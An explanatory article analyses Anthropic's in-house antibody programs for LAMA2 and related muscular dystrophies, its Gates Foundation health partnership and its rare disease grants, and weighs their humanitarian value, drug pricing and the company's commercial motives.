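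Years of life lost are a fairer measure than patient counts, because a child with severe LAMA2 disease loses many more years than an adult who develops heart failure at 60. About 60 babies a year are born with LAMA2 disease in the United States and the European Union. A perfect drug that reached all of them and gave each 50 more years would save 3,000 years of life for each year's births. If each person who dies of Chagas disease loses 15 years, those deaths add up to about 150,000 lost years of life annually. A new Chagas drug would match the perfect LAMA2 drug by preventing only 2% of those deaths.

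Even 2% isn't guaranteed, though. Only about 1% of people infected with Chagas disease get treated, largely because most don't know they have it. A better drug would need better testing too, which Anthropic's antibody designers can't provide. Tropical diseases also don't always affect more people than the two dystrophies do. Sleeping sickness, with a few hundred reported cases a year, now affects fewer.

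Rare diseases become a better choice for the mission if Anthropic can treat many of them. The children born each year in the two regions would lose about 60,000 years of life to twenty diseases as common and as severe as LAMA2 disease, which is no longer small compared with the loss from Chagas disease. Much of the humanitarian case therefore depends on Kauderer-Abrams's prediction that a few people could run ten or twenty programs. If each program needs a full-sized team, Anthropic could help more people by assigning the same scientists to one common tropical infection.

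### Price and access

Rare inherited diseases also affect people in poor countries, although companies sell most rare disease drugs in rich ones. If LAMA2 disease is equally common everywhere, about 1,000 affected babies are born each year worldwide, only about 6% of them in the United States or the European Union. The true share may be lower, because inherited diseases of this type are more common where cousins often marry. Most affected babies born elsewhere probably never get a genetic diagnosis, let alone a drug.

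The price of Welgemda, nearly $1 million a year, suggests what a company might charge for Anthropic's antibody. Making the antibody should cost far less. A child who weighs 20 kilograms would need about 5 grams a year at the dose assumed earlier, which would cost about $5,000 if small batches cost $1,000 per gram. The owner would also have to maintain the manufacturing process, monitor patients for side effects and deal with regulators. If that cost $10 million a year, spread across 360 patients in the United States and Europe, it would add about $28,000 per patient. A price of around $35,000 a year might therefore cover the running costs. Anything above that would go toward past research, failed projects or profit.

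American children would probably get the drug even at a very high price, because Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes and many disabled children, generally has to cover FDA-approved drugs, though it can set conditions. European health systems bargain over prices and sometimes refuse to pay. In most poor countries, few families could afford even $35,000, and children would need hospital infusions every two weeks for life. Anthropic's antibody would have to be donated or heavily subsidized to reach most of the children who need it.

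Whoever holds the rights to the antibody when it is approved will set its price. If Anthropic licenses it to a drug company, Anthropic will lose control of the price unless the license caps it. DNDi often writes conditions on affordable supply into its agreements with companies, and Anthropic could do the same. That would make the license less valuable to the buyer, but Anthropic could afford to accept less money.

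A promise not to enforce patents in poor countries would help less for an antibody than for ordinary tablets. Another manufacturer can copy a simple chemical from its formula, but to copy an antibody it has to develop its own cells and manufacturing process and then show that the result is close enough to the original. Nobody is likely to do that for so few patients. Anthropic would have to share its cells and methods as well, or supply the drug itself, as Merck does with ivermectin.

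Sharing data is cheaper and could begin immediately. Anthropic already reported in October that the LAMA2 antibody binds laminin α4, so other researchers can test the idea themselves. Full results from later experiments would be even more useful, particularly if the antibody fails, because the Basel and Rutgers groups are trying to repair the same connection by other means.

### What the company gains

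Anthropic doesn't need income from the drugs. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. A LAMA2 drug that earned $135 million a year would add 0.2% to that. Even the $1 billion a year that analysts expect from Welgemda would add only 1.5%.

The programs could be worth much more if they help Anthropic sell Claude. Taking one antibody from its present stage to approval might cost $60 million to $120 million, based on rough estimates for the preclinical work and trials. If what Anthropic learned raised its total sales by just 1%, it would gain about $670 million a year. Drug companies are large customers, and BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* lists Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie among those using Claude. A modest chance of better products for such customers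 would justify the expense even without the public benefit.

Two treatments for dying children also make a more appealing story for investors than software that checks manufacturing documents. Anthropic filed its share sale documents on 26 October, described its muscular dystrophy programs on 27 October, and was a listed company 23 days later. The day after the shares began trading, CBS News presented curing disease as the company's plan for growth and profit. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had bought Mithril in July and had to disclose it at some point.

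The work may also help Anthropic hire biologists. Those who could earn good salaries at a drug company may prefer to work on diseases the industry ignores, and Anthropic needs them to improve Claude whether or not its own drugs succeed.

### The Gates Foundation partnership and the rare disease grants

Anthropic has two other programs for neglected diseases, and both look more like conventional charity.

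Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have together committed $200 million in grants, free use of Claude and technical help over four years. The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries, but the commitment also covers education and efforts to raise incomes. Anthropic says the partnership is meant to bring AI's benefits to areas "where markets alone will not". Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team runs the partnership, whereas the drug programs belong to the division that sells Claude to the drug industry.

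Polio is one of three conditions the partners will start with. They want to use Claude to screen possible vaccines before laboratory work begins. Better vaccines would be useful even though polio is close to eradication, because the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can occasionally regain its strength and spread where few children are vaccinated.

Anthropic also wants to look for drugs against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. By its figures, HPV causes about 350,000 deaths a year, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. That is nearly 1,000 deaths a day, more than the estimated number of Americans living with LAMA2 disease. Good vaccines exist, but they don't clear existing infections, so a drug could help women who missed vaccination.

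Preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, kills tens of thousands of women each year, and delivering the baby is still the only cure. Although it is also common in rich countries, it is neglected because companies are wary of testing drugs in pregnant women, given the risk to the baby and the possibility of lawsuits.

For malaria and tuberculosis, the partnership aims to improve forecasts rather than develop new drugs. The Institute for Disease Modeling, a research group within the foundation, predicts where these diseases will spread and where treatment would do the most good. Connecting its models to Claude should let health officials use them without specialist training. This could save lives much sooner than a new drug, because the medicines already exist and the difficulty is often getting them where they are needed.

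The rare disease grants from July 2026 are much smaller, each providing $50,000 in free use of Claude. Anthropic's partner is the Monarch Initiative, an international group that links databases of genes, symptoms and diseases, including animal data. These links can help doctors identify a patient's disease or help researchers find an existing mouse with a similar fault. The grants suit the thousands of rare diseases that have a few publications but no clinical trial. However, free use of Claude won't pay for the cells and mice that a small research group may be short of.

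| Effort | What it provides | Diseases | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house drug programs | Staff, laboratory work and money for new drugs | LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, α-dystroglycanopathies | Patients with a few rare inherited diseases, mainly in rich countries at first |
| Gates Foundation partnership | Part of $200 million in grants, free use of Claude and technical help | Polio, HPV, preeclampsia; forecasts for malaria and tuberculosis | People in poor countries, and pregnant women everywhere |
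| Rare disease grants | $50,000 in free use of Claude per project | Many rare genetic diseases | Researchers working on diseases that few others study |

The Gates partnership is a partial answer to the objection that Anthropic has ignored diseases of the poor. It could help more people than the in-house programs, and by that measure it better fits a mission to benefit humanity. But none of the five diseases it covers is on WHO's list of neglected tropical diseases, and Anthropic is helping other scientists work on them rather than developing a drug itself. The whole partnership, including its education and farming work, is worth only half of what Anthropic paid for Coefficient Bio.

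The three efforts therefore leave out diseases such as Chagas, which has millions of patients and only poor drugs. Anthropic's customers may help with such diseases. Sanofi, which donates the new treatment for sleeping sickness, already uses Claude. DNDi could use it too, if it can get access to the strongest models.

### Charity, business or both

A critic could fairly say that Anthropic is presenting commercial research as charity. It chose diseases that wouldn't upset its customers, and it can use what it learns in a product. Taking one antibody to approval would use less than 0.1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand in October, before it sold shares to the public. If relieving illness were the main purpose, Anthropic could give the same money to DNDi, where it might pay for a new drug. Meanwhile, the company gets good publicity for treatments that may never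 reach a patient. Free use of Claude also costs Anthropic less than its listed value suggests, and it leads scientists to rely on a product they may later pay for.

Defenders can reply that a treatment helps a child just as much if its developer also profits. Drug companies have always profited from treating common diseases, and public benefit law requires directors to balance interests, not to sacrifice one for another. Self-interest can also make the work more secure. DNDi had to cut its research when its donors gave less, while a program that improves Anthropic's main product has supporters inside the company even when money is short. A gift to DNDi might produce one drug, but if Anthropic learns how to make early research much cheaper, DNDi and everyone else could use the improved tools.

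The critics are probably right that Anthropic's main motive is commercial, since commercial reasons explain the choice of diseases better than the mission does. The programs can still help patients, and there is little reason to prefer that Anthropic learn drug development by working on another arthritis drug.

Timing weakens the defenders' argument, however. Anthropic gets most of what it wants early. It got publicity from the announcements, and it can learn a great deal about designing molecules and managing laboratories before any patient takes the drug. Patients benefit only after years of expensive trials, which will teach Anthropic less per dollar about how to improve Claude. The company's interests therefore match the patients' less well after the preclinical stage, when the LAMA2 program will need either a buyer who expects to profit or directors who are willing to spend money mainly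 for the patients' sake. Delaware law allows directors to do this but does not require it.
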